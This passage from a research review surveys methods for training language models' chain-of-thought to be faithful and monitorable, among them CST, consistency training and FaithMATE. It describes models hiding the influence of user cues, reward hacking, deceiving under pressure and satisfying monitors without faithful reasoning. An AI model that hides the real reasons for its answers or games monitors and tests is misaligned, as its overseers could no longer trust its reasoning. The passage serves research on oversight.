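| Wrong answer already given in the model's name | 33% | 32% | 25% |
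| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The rate fell by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the other eight. Fine-tuning on plain questions accounts for part of this drop, since the control's average fell by 12%. Varying the wording of the cue also helped, since the average reduction was only 20% when Chua and colleagues trained on a single version of the suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases.

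The two weakest results have plausible explanations. A wrong argument gives the model flawed steps to copy, whereas the other cues mostly only point to an option. When the problem is the order of the options, the prompt contains no extra text for the model to ignore.

Chua and colleagues treat a lower rate as evidence of greater faithfulness because models hardly ever mention these cues. They read 1,040 responses in which a model had followed a cue, and found acknowledgments for only two of the biases. When the cue was a suggested answer, 4% of these responses acknowledged it before training and none did afterwards. The method therefore makes misleading traces less common, but it doesn't make models more likely to acknowledge the cues they still follow.

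Training does reduce biased reasoning that a reviewer would probably miss. On MMLU, it cut the share of GPT-3.5's responses containing biased but logically coherent reasoning for the wrong answer from 27.2% to 15.1%. In one example, the model normally reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured the opposite answer, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients.

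The model may mostly have learned to ignore the cue rather than anything about how to reason. Training on answers alone still reduced bias in its written reasoning by 30% on the eight other biases.

According to Pres and colleagues, who cite Irpan and colleagues (2025) and Imran and colleagues (2026), later work has trained the same kind of invariance into models' outputs, internal activations and rates of behaviour. They also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models deliberately built to study such faults. One possible cause is a bad starting point, because a consistency loss can spread whatever behaviour it takes as its target.

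### Training the model to admit the cue

In February 2026, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, took the other approach. Their method, CST for short, doesn't try to stop the model from deferring to a user or a supposed Stanford professor. It rewards traces that let a simulator predict what the model would answer to a changed question. With cues, one round of training works like this:

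1. A program adds a cue to a question. The question with the cue is q, and the plain version is the changed question q′.
2. The model writes a trace t and an answer a for q, and gives an answer a′ to q′.
3. The simulator reads q, t and a, and predicts a′. It also makes a prediction without seeing t.
4. If the trace led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state how the cue affected the answer. The program allows up to ten attempts and keeps a rewrite only if the simulator now predicts a′ correctly.
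5. Training makes the good traces more likely and the bad ones less likely.

The two predictions give two scores:

with trace = [simulator(q, t, a, q′) = a′]

without trace = [simulator(q, a, q′) = a′]

The trace helped the simulator if the score is higher with the trace, and misled it if the score is lower. In the physics example, a simulator that sees only the answer B will probably wrongly predict B for the plain question. If it can also read in the trace that friction points to C but the user prefers B, it can correctly predict C.

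Writing t⁺, a⁺ for a good response and t⁻, a⁻ for a bad one, the loss is

loss = −R log p(t⁺, a⁺ | q) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(t⁻, a⁻ | q) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A complete trace always has a very low probability, so the second term would have almost no effect if the program applied it to the trace as a whole. Presumably it applies the term to each token.

By default, the weight R is 5 for traces that helped or misled the simulator, and lower for the rest. A trace can help only when the simulator would otherwise be wrong, which usually means that the cue has changed the model's answer. A high weight therefore has the side effect of training the model to follow cues as well as to mention them. Hase and Potts report that for large enough models, a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant, and that a lower weight can both improve monitoring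 and reduce that influence.

In a variant of the method, a language model writes a related question by making more general changes, such as replacing a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases or changing "most" to "least". The program keeps the new question only if the simulator and the trained model answer it differently. If their answers matched, the simulator could predict the model's answer just by giving its own.

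### Why rewriting was faster

CST can also run as plain reinforcement learning, with several sampled traces per question and no rewriting. Hase and Potts compared this version with the rewriting version on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, using eight samples per question for reinforcement learning and one for rewriting.

| | Rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a monitoring score of 78% | 2 hours | Over 10 hours |
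| Score on cues not used in training | 81% | About 67% |
| Average trace length (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes, so if none of the model's eight traces mentions the professor, it has no good example to learn from. The rewriter supplies one almost every time, because it only has to add a statement that the cue affected the answer. For general changes to the question, it produced a successful rewrite within ten attempts for only 70–80% of traces. Hase and Potts combined rewriting with 16 samples per question for these changes.

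The difference in length also matters to people who read traces. Reinforcement learning made all traces longer, probably because longer traces tended to disclose more. Rewriting changed what the traces disclosed without adding words.

### What the simulator learned from the traces

The monitoring score is the G-mean, which combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms:

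G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers left unflagged)

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If cues change 35% of answers, a simulator that always predicts no influence is right 65% of the time, but its G-mean is zero. The paper's abstract reports its main result as a gain of 35 "accuracy points", but the gain is in G-mean, for gpt-oss-120b on MMLU. On four other sets of questions, about logical entailment, ethics and law, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. The scores of a simulator given only the answers barely changed, so the improvement came from the traces.

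One of the paper's examples is an online post by a woman who ate the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user and didn't mention the suggestion. After training, it still agreed, but it wrote in its trace that the act was inconsiderate, that it would normally answer yes, and that it was answering no to match the user's view.

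Asking a model for honesty helps much less than CST. When Hase and Potts told Qwen3-235B exactly how the simulator test worked, its G-mean rose by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 for CST. The training usually lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

CST largely failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. On Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. These results come from separate training runs, so poor transfer between the two kinds of cue can't fully explain the gap. The model trained on four cues against an answer fitted its training examples perfectly but still did badly on new questions with the same cues. Weak cues don't explain the failure either, since cues against an answer changed 18% of answers, compared with 22% for cues in favour. Hase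 and Potts suspect that the model handles negation poorly. The failure is still surprising, because every question had only two options, so ruling one out amounts to recommending the other.

General changes to the question brought much smaller gains, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, and not all of that came from better traces. The advantage of seeing the trace grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the entailment questions and from 1.5 to 3 points on one of the two ethics sets. On the other ethics set and the law questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers became easier to predict without the trace. There was no gain on MMLU.

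A further experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen, and could only guess which cue to discuss. A trace can't cover every way a question might change, so one that leaves out an unexpected factor isn't necessarily unfaithful. A cue already in the prompt is much easier for a trace to cover, which is one reason not to treat the 35-point gain as a measure of faithfulness in general.

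### Admitting to exploiting a flawed reward

Models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in their grading, such as a leaked answer key, instead of doing the task. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained models to acknowledge when they do this. As Hase and Potts describe the method, a language model looks for traces that leave out a cue's influence and rewrites them to mention it. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the rewritten traces.

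CST uses the same rewriting but checks whether each trace helps the simulator predict the model's other answer. It also trains against bad traces, which may help prevent false confessions. In Hase and Potts's own comparison on gpt-oss-120b, CST raised the G-mean by 27 points and the earlier method by 5. CST trains directly for this kind of score, so the comparison favours it somewhat.

### Rewarding what a monitor can see

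In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of changes to the question and didn't limit answers to two options. Some of their training prompts add a relevant fact or a suggested answer. Others pressure the model to fail a test on purpose or to deceive someone. Each prompt's target is the answer that the added text favours. One of their three training methods is GRPO. A separate language model judges the answer and the trace, each without seeing the other, and the reward depends on both judgments.

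| | Trace credits the added text and commits to the target | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not match | −2 | 0 |

The reward penalises disagreement between trace and answer, but it also favours following the user's suggestion and admitting it over answering independently. Suppose the model writes four responses to the physics question. One follows the user's suggestion and admits it (+4), one follows it silently (−2), and two ignore it and answer C (0 each). The two independent answers score below the average of 0.5, so training makes them slightly less likely. On the deception prompts, the model earns more for lying openly than for telling the truth.

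The reward can also encourage the model to claim falsely that the user influenced its answer, because nobody checks what it would have answered without the added text. If it would have chosen B anyway, a trace that accurately leaves out the user's influence gets −2, and a trace that falsely reports it gets +4.

The other two training methods avoid most of this problem. Both give a frozen copy of the model private guidance on how to describe the role of the added text, including when the model rejects it. In one method, the copy writes complete responses for the model to imitate. In the other, the model writes its own responses, and the copy shows which words it would have been more likely to use at each point in the trace. This second method leaves the answer out of the loss, so it doesn't directly train the model to give in to the added text.

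### How many real effects does a monitor catch?

Measurement is also harder because the model might have given the same answer anyway. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses choose B when the user suggests it, and 20 of 100 choose B without the suggestion. At least 40 of the 60 must then be due to the suggestion. If a monitor reads the 60 traces and flags 42 of them, these counts don't show what share of the answers caused by the suggestion it caught, because some of the flagged responses might have chosen B anyway.

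If the monitor flagged all 40, it caught 100%. But it may have flagged the 20 responses that would have been B anyway and only 22 of the other 40, which is 55%. The data can't settle which is right. Fu, Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of target answers with and without the added text, and let f be the share of target answers with the added text that the monitor flags. If p₁ is greater than p₀ and R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, then

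max(0, (f + R − 1) / R) ≤ share of caused answers flagged ≤ min(1, f / R)

In the example, R is 2/3 and f is 0.7, which gives the same bounds of 55% and 100%. The two bounds are equal when the model never gives the target answer without the added text. The upper bound equals a measure that Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025, so scores based on that measure are the most favourable estimates of a monitor's performance.

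Fu, Li and colleagues score a model by multiplying each bound by the share of non-target answers that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The table gives the lower and upper scores, out of 100, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor.

| Model | Before | Imitating guided responses | Reinforcement learning | Guidance on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4–75.9 | 78.2–83.0 | 83.1–83.8 | 72.9–82.5 |
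| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3–73.5 | 72.3–75.5 | 68.4–74.3 | 70.3–74.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 36.6–45.8 | 50.6–65.3 | 61.6–76.3 | 45.8–57.2 |

Three models, three methods and three monitors give 27 comparisons. The upper score rose in all of them and the lower score in 26. A stricter test requires the lower score after training to exceed the upper score before it, so that even the least favourable reading shows progress. The published figures meet this test in 14 of the 27 comparisons, before allowing for sampling error. The evidence is strong for Mistral with reinforcement learning under two of the monitors, and much weaker for Qwen3.5-9B.

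These scores measure detection, so a model could improve on them while giving in more often. In one example, the prompt asks a product manager how to advertise a VPN app that is marketed as private but collects user data, and adds that downloads and a promotion depend on it. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B rejected deception in its trace but promoted the app's privacy in its answer. In the examples from after training, its answers were equally deceptive, and its traces openly linked them to the pressure for downloads. Monitors flagged the original trace in 1 of 12 judgments and the new traces every time.

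Fu, Li and colleagues caution that higher scores don't establish better faithfulness. Researchers disagree about whether developers should reward traces for what they disclose, since a model might just learn to satisfy the monitor.

### The case for training on consistency in general

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should treat problems such as sycophancy and unfaithful traces as one kind of failure. Sycophancy is a failure of invariance, because a model should give the same answer to two questions that differ only in the user's opinion. An unfaithful trace is a mismatch between what a model does and what it says it does. They score each pair of responses 0 if it satisfies the required relation and −1 if it doesn't, and train the model to raise the average score.

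A practical argument for training models to be consistent is that consistency is easier to judge than to produce. Another language model can often tell that two answers conflict without knowing which one is right, so training doesn't need a supply of correct answers. Developers could also use the same methods of generating related questions, training models and evaluating them for many different properties.

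For traces, they start with a question q, a trace t and an answer a. They then make a changed question q′ by altering something that the trace described as decisive, and record the new answer a′. In the notation used here, the score is roughly

consistency = [a and a′ both match what t implies] − 1

If the reasoning in a trace is that the block slides because the surface is icy, q′ might replace the ice with sandpaper. If the model's answer is still that the block slides, it scores −1. Pres and colleagues note that this kind of score has mostly been used to evaluate traces, but that developers can also train on it.

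The score has a serious gap as a training target, because the trace determines what gets tested. If the four sentences about friction never mention the user, q′ will change the friction and leave the user's remark in place, so the model could pass while the remark still influences its answer. CST catches this because its program removes the cue whether or not the trace mentions it, but someone has to know in advance which cues to test.

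Training can also fix a mismatch between description and behaviour by changing either one. CST changes the description. Pres and colleagues expect the two approaches to support each other, since a model that can identify its own faults provides material for correcting them. The VPN example shows that describing a fault accurately doesn't automatically correct it.

One objection they discuss is that someone still has to specify which responses ought to agree, which may be as hard as the original problem. They reply that specifying a relation between responses is often easier than specifying the right behaviour directly. They also concede that too much consistency could hurt on tasks where context should affect the answer, as with the remark from the physicist who set the exam. How often this happens is an open question.

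### Checking the trace against a supplied text

Some recent papers use "faithful" to mean that a text supplied with the question supports each step of a trace. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls this context faithfulness and distinguishes it from the usual sense, which it calls process faithfulness. A step can have either property without the other.

FaithRL, which Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, developed for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, rewards support sentence by sentence:

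- If the answer is right, each sentence earns +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not, with deductions for repetition.
- If the answer is wrong, every sentence earns −1.

When a checking program finds an unsupported sentence, it cuts the trace just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. Training can then compare two traces that share a sound beginning and differ only in what follows. Without this step, the share of answers supported by the text fell from 79.8% to 67.2% on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

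On questions about news articles, FaithRL lowered the share of unsupported sentences in that model's traces from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right. GRPO with an outcome reward made the traces less well supported, although the answers improved.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported sentences do harm when the answer is right. For each case, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions based on those sentences and kept the one that caused the most errors. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of the selected questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. Selecting questions this way makes the rates overstate the problem, but they still suggest that many of the sentences reflected real misreadings of the article.

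GRACE is primarily a benchmark of 2,044 reasoning steps that people labelled as supported or unsupported. Pham and colleagues also trained a process reward model on a larger set of steps labelled by language models, then added its scores to the answer reward in GRPO. The table shows the average percentage of steps that Qwen3.5-27B judged to be supported.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
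|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

The step reward helped at every model size and also improved the answers, but the gain over the untrained model was large only for the smallest model. Qwen3.5-27B also helped label the training data, so some of the gain may come from matching its preferences. A Gemma model gave similar scores.

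Neither reward tests whether the answer used the supported steps. Suppose the physics question came with a textbook page. The page could support all four sentences about friction, earning them full marks, even though the model chose B because of the user's remark. If the model instead wrote that it chose B because the user suggested it, a checker comparing this sentence with the textbook would probably find no support for it. FaithRL would then penalise the admission that CST trains the model to make.

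## Whether the gains carry over to other tests and tasks

Most results so far come from testing a model with the same kind of change used in its training. A model that really depends on its trace should also do better on other tests, and on questions unlike those in its training. The partial results described above are mixed. CSR kept about a third of its gain on new datasets, and training a model to ignore one cue had less than half as much effect on other biases as on that cue.

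FRODO trains a model on swapped traces, and its gains carried over very poorly to other tests. Wang and colleagues re-ran it as a baseline for CASE. The table shows, before and after FRODO training, the share of StrategyQA answers that changed when they swapped the trace or replaced it with dots, and the early-answering score.

| Model | Swapped trace | Filler tokens | Early answering |
|---|---|---|---|
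| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.612 → 0.994 | 0.708 → 0.382 | 0.324 → 0.185 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.628 → 0.962 | 0.926 → 0.290 | 0.273 → 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.734 → 0.984 | 0.734 → 0.436 | 0.380 → 0.223 |

After training, swapping the trace changed almost every answer, but removing all or part of it had less effect than before. FRODO's losses always include a trace, so they don't discourage the model from answering from the question alone when the trace is missing.

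### Sixty models and six tests

Sun, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) studied the question more systematically in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They distinguish contextual faithfulness, tested by altering the question or the trace, from parametric faithfulness, tested by altering the model's parameters, as in the unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues.

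Their framework, FaithMATE, works like this:

1. The model writes 40 traces for a training question.
2. A program scores each trace with one test, the target.
3. The highest-scoring trace becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, whether or not their answers are correct.
4. The model trains on the preferred traces alone (SFT) or on the pairs (DPO).
5. The researchers run all the tests on the trained model and subtract the untrained model's scores.

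They used five targets: early answering, added mistakes, filler tokens, paraphrasing and unlearning. With three models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), two datasets (OpenBookQA and LogiQA) and two kinds of training, this made 60 trained models. The scores are

trace test = p(a | q, t) − p(a | q, altered t)

unlearning test = number of steps whose unlearning changes the answer / number of steps

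If replacing the trace with dots lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the filler-token score is 0.2. If unlearning one step out of five changes the answer, the unlearning score is also 0.2. Paraphrasing scores start below zero, and a rise towards zero means rewording the trace disturbs the answer less.

A sixth test, CC-SHAP, was too slow to use as a target. It estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the trace and to the answer, then measures how well the two sets of contributions match.

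The table gives the average gains in percentage points, first on OpenBookQA and then on LogiQA. The LogiQA figures in the last row leave out one run.

| Trained on | Early answering | Added mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | +2.9 / +2.4 | −0.4 / +0.3 | +1.9 / +3.3 | −0.2 / +1.8 | +3.2 / +0.8 |
| Added mistakes | +2.3 / +1.8 | +3.6 / +6.0 | +1.3 / +2.7 | −1.9 / +0.5 | +1.0 / +1.9 |
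| Filler tokens | +3.0 / +1.2 | +1.1 / +0.8 | +1.8 / +2.5 | −0.2 / +1.1 | +4.0 / +2.6 |
| Paraphrasing | +2.3 / +0.7 | −0.5 / +2.1 | +2.0 / +1.5 | +0.9 / +1.8 | +2.1 / +1.8 |
| Unlearning | +2.2 / +2.2 | +0.3 / +2.1 | +2.0 / +2.2 | −1.9 / +0.5 | +4.8 / +3.2 |

Training raised the target score in 55 of the 60 runs, but the gains were small. On OpenBookQA, unlearning a reasoning step changed the answer for about 19% of steps before training on that score and about 24% afterwards.

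Training on one of the four trace tests raised the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, which is more than the half expected by chance but far from reliable. Early answering and filler tokens benefited most often from training on the other tests, probably because both remove text. Training on added mistakes tended to conflict with paraphrasing, and worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs. A model that learns to react to changes in its trace may also react to harmless ones. The researchers read ten paraphrases from one affected model and found that they generally kept the original meaning, so bad paraphrases probably weren't the cause.

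Sun and colleagues got much larger gains from merging, which adds together the parameter changes from two separately trained versions of a model. On OpenBookQA, Llama's early-answering score was 0.121 before training, 0.148 after training on early answering and 0.167 after training on filler tokens. Merging those two versions raised it to 0.376. The paraphrasing score moved further from zero, from −0.022 to −0.040. Some of the gain may come from changing the model more, which the researchers could check by doubling a single version's change.

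### Is unlearning the better target?

Sun and colleagues conclude that training on either parametric or contextual faithfulness can improve the other. They consider parametric faithfulness the more reliable target because training on it improves contextual faithfulness more consistently than the reverse.

The counts are too close to show that gains carry over better in one direction than the other. Training on a trace test raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 runs (83%), and training on the unlearning score raised contextual scores, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%). The researchers excluded Llama's SFT run on LogiQA from the second count because its contextual scores were exceptionally poor. With that run included, the count is 48 of 60 (80%), or 36 of 48 (75%) on just the four trace tests used as training targets in the other direction. Three other Llama runs on LogiQA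 lowered three of the four trace-test scores, and the totals include them.

The direction of the asymmetry also seems to depend on the model and dataset. Sun and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for two of their six combinations:

| | Trace test as target: effect on unlearning score | Unlearning as target: effect on trace tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, LogiQA | 2 up, 5 down, 1 unclear | 7 up, 0 down, 1 unclear |
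| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenBookQA | 7 up, 0 down, 1 unclear | 5 up, 2 down, 1 unclear |

Gemma's results fit their conclusion very well, but Llama's show the opposite pattern. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of test questions, so results could vary more across repeated training runs.

To explain the asymmetry, the researchers looked at which traces each test had selected for training. About 95% of the traces with the best unlearning scores also counted as contextually faithful, but only 15–25% of the traces that a trace test ranked first were also ranked first by the unlearning test. These figures use different standards, since a trace can count as faithful much more easily than it can rank first out of 40. Also, if two tests rank the same trace first, they agree in both directions.

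Computing time is another reason to doubt that unlearning is the better training target. Scoring one example by unlearning took about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.04 seconds using filler tokens. Training on the filler-token score achieved about four-fifths of the gain on the unlearning test that training directly on the unlearning score did. Sun and colleagues also warn that the unlearning test is poorly suited to maths and code, because making a model unlearn a number or an operator can make it worse at unrelated problems.

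Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (submitted in July 2026), reprints the study word for word, so it adds no independent evidence. It presents the study as part of a wider argument that no single measure of an explanation is enough across all tasks.

### Better traces or just more training?

Some of the clearest improvements were in traces that had previously contradicted their answers. On a question about which brake pads would stop a car quickest, Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning before training supported dry pads, but its answer was wet pads. After training, the answer was still wet pads, and the reasoning was that water bonds the pad to the wheel and increases friction. The early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The trace now supports the answer, but both are wrong, and the model may have generated the claim about water to fit an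 answer it had already selected.

The gains may also have little to do with how the program selected the traces. On OpenBookQA, training on traces selected with the filler-token test raised the early-answering and unlearning scores more than the filler-token score. This suggests that fine-tuning on the model's own traces may have a general effect, whichever test is used to select them. Greater confidence may also have raised the scores. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in all 30 runs, and a model that is more confident in its answer has more probability to lose when its trace is damaged. This can't be the whole explanation, because most LogiQA scores rose even though average accuracy hardly changed. A model trained on randomly chosen traces would be a useful control, but Sun and colleagues compare only with the model before fine-tuning.

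Tanneru, Ley and colleagues ran something close to this control in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on traces it had written, with or without selecting those that scored best on a graded version of early answering. The table shows the resulting faithfulness scores, with margins of 0.02 to 0.03. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

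| Fine-tuned on | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Correct answers without traces | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| One trace per question, no selection | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| The highest-scoring of those traces | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| The best of ten traces per question | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| The highest-scoring of those best traces | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

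On LogiQA, training on unselected traces accounted for most of the gain, and selecting the traces added at most 0.02. On TruthfulQA, selecting the traces seems to have helped, but training on answers without any traces helped about as much. On AQuA, nothing made a clear difference.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B made its traces more faithful on TruthfulQA, but accuracy fell by about 20%. Tanneru and colleagues also tried two methods that don't retrain the model. Putting faithful examples in the prompt usually raised faithfulness but often lowered accuracy, and editing the model's internal activity had little effect. They conclude that the gains were marginal and didn't carry over between datasets.

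FaithMATE's SFT runs on early answering nearly repeat this experiment with other models. The target score rose in all six runs, but only by about 2 points on average, which supports the original conclusion that the gains are limited.

### From one dataset to another

Sun and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues also tested CASE on datasets the models hadn't been trained on. They trained each of their three models on ARC-Challenge and tested it on OpenBookQA, which also consists of multiple-choice science questions. For a much larger shift, they then trained each model on the yes/no questions in StrategyQA and tested it on the multiple-choice questions in ARC-Easy.

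The alternatives were the same as in the main experiment, including two kinds of fine-tuning. One was a version of Tanneru and colleagues' method that uses all traces with correct answers without selecting them for faithfulness, so it is in effect a test of ordinary fine-tuning.

The other was *FoCus*, in which Lin, Sun and Weng (2025) list the conditions in a problem, build the reasoning on them, and fine-tune a model on the resulting traces. In the crayons problem, the conditions would be that Jessie has 20 dollars, buys four packs and pays 2 dollars for each. Stating the conditions first should make it harder for the model to overlook one, but the method doesn't directly train the answer to depend on the trace. Lin, Sun and Weng report that average faithfulness on four benchmarks rose by up to 31% for Nemotron-7B and 29% for Qwen3-8B.

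Averaged over the six combinations of model and transfer, the combined faithfulness scores were:

| Method | Combined score on new datasets |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.366 |
| Fine-tuning on correct traces | 0.310 |
| FRODO | 0.365 |
| FoCus | 0.328 |
| CASE | 0.650 |

The FoCus average is probably too low. One of its six scores is listed as 0.332, but the four measures that make up that score give 0.540. Correcting that score would raise the average to about 0.363, almost the same as the untrained model's.

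The results behind FRODO's average vary widely. After training on ARC-Challenge, Llama scored 0.589 on OpenBookQA, up from 0.366 without training, but Qwen3-8B scored only 0.233, down from 0.455. After training on StrategyQA, Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Easy dropped from 96.4% to 67.4% and the DeepSeek model's from 85.6% to 56.2%. These drops may have occurred because the answering model was trained only on yes/no questions and struggled with four options.

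CASE kept accuracy within about a point of the untrained model in five of the six cases and raised it by 3.8 points in the other. Its high faithfulness scores are weaker evidence of learning that carries over, because most of the improvement comes from the mask, which needs no training and works on any dataset. The table compares combined scores on ARC-Easy:

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with mask | CASE trained on StrategyQA | CASE trained on ARC-Easy |
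|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.627 | 0.614 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.279 | 0.580 | 0.626 | 0.637 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.696 | 0.674 |

On average, adding the mask to an untrained model gives about 92% of the gain that CASE achieves after training on StrategyQA. The training slightly increases the gain for two models and slightly reduces it for Llama. Measuring how well the training itself carries over would require testing the trained models on new datasets without the mask.

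### Who has repeated the experiments

Wang and colleagues' runs are also the best outside check on FRODO. They confirm that it makes answers follow swapped traces on StrategyQA, but not that it improves accuracy. FRODO beat ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison by Paul and colleagues. In the re-run, it beat fine-tuning on correct traces in only 3 of 12 comparisons, two of them by a single question out of 500. The re-run used newer models and mostly different datasets, so the original result could still hold for the models that Paul and colleagues trained.

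The evidence for FoCus is also mixed. On Qwen3-8B, which both teams used, the combined score rose from 0.332 to 0.369 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.542 to 0.561 on LogiQA, but fell from 0.598 to 0.576 on StrategyQA. These results come from researchers promoting a competing method. They kept the baselines' original settings where they could, but those settings may not suit newer models.

The summary table gives one main result for each method. The starting figures for FRODO and CSR come from ordinary fine-tuning, and those for the other methods come from the untrained model. "None found" means none of the studies named so far repeated the experiment, so a replication may exist elsewhere.

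| Method | Largest model trained | Change used in training | Change used in testing | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Outside replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRODO, Paul and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Swapped trace | Swapped trace | Indirect effect 32.2 → 39.9 points (T5-3B, StrategyQA) | 65.1% → 82.1% | Partial, by Wang and colleagues |
| Selected traces, Tanneru and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo (size undisclosed) | Shortened trace, to select examples | Shortened trace | 0.40 → 0.51 (LogiQA) | 47% → 43% | Similar small gains in FaithMATE |
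| CSR, Akter and colleagues | Llama-2-13B in the main tests | Altered operators | Altered operators | COS 22.4% → 85.1% (GSM8K) | 81.3% → 80.5% | None found |
| FRIT, Swaroop and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Replaced steps | Replaced steps | Important steps 63.2% → 66.6% (Mistral-7B, GSM8K) | 35.0% → 42.6% | None found |
| *FoCus* | 8 billion parameters | None | Several tests in the re-run | Up to 31% higher in the original study | 91.8% → 89.2% in the re-run (Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge) | Mixed, by Wang and colleagues |
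| CST, Hase and Potts | Qwen3-235B | Added cues | Added cues | G-mean up 35.9 points | Usually 1–2 points lower | None found |
| CoT Gradient, Jia and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | None | Wrong hints | About 90% of traces that follow a hint contain it (Qwen2.5-7B) | Similar to standard GRPO | None found |
| FaithMATE with unlearning as target, Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Unlearned steps, to select examples | Unlearned steps and altered traces | Up 4.8 points on unlearning, 0.7 on trace tests (OpenBookQA) | Up 5.5 points | None found |
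| CASE, Wang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Swapped trace, added cue or missing question | Removed or swapped trace, swapped question | Combined score 0.165 → 0.646 (Llama, ARC-Easy) | 92.2% → 94.4% | None found |

Basu and Chakraborty ran a modified form of CSR but didn't measure faithfulness afterwards, so their run doesn't count as a replication. The evidence for the large gains reported for CSR, CST and CASE therefore still comes only from their developers' own experiments.

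## How a model can meet the objective without faithful reasoning

A model can score well on these tests without reasoning faithfully. Most of the training objectives check whether the answer changes when someone alters the trace or the question. A model can learn to produce the right pattern of changes while getting its answers from somewhere other than the trace. These objectives can also penalise useful habits, such as correcting mistakes.

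### Reacting to damage

Suppose a model solves the crayons problem from the question alone and uses the trace only to look for mistakes:

- If the trace looks intact, the model gives the answer it got from the question.
- If the trace looks damaged, it gives some other answer.

This model never relies on an intact trace. Under CSR it would do as well as a model that followed every step, because its task loss is low after the intact trace, the KL term is high after the broken one, and its COS is 100%. *SCOTT* makes the shortcut even easier by labelling its altered examples.

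The evidence that trained models meet the objective without faithful reasoning is indirect. The CSR model changed its answer nearly half the time even when the edited operator had no bearing on the result. As evidence against it, Akter and colleagues report that on HotpotQA, CSR raised the precision of answer changes from 41.2% to 89.5% and their recall from 55.7% to 92.1%. This should mean that most changes followed edits that mattered and most such edits changed the answer. But a model that only checked the reasoning for visible errors would also get high figures, since the edits that matter are usually the ones that leave such errors.

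The shortcut requires a model to recognise when its reasoning has been damaged, and released models are bad at this. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. They altered half of the traces, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked them whether it had. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most models did no better than chance even when the last half of the trace was missing. In early trials without the warning, all results were at chance.

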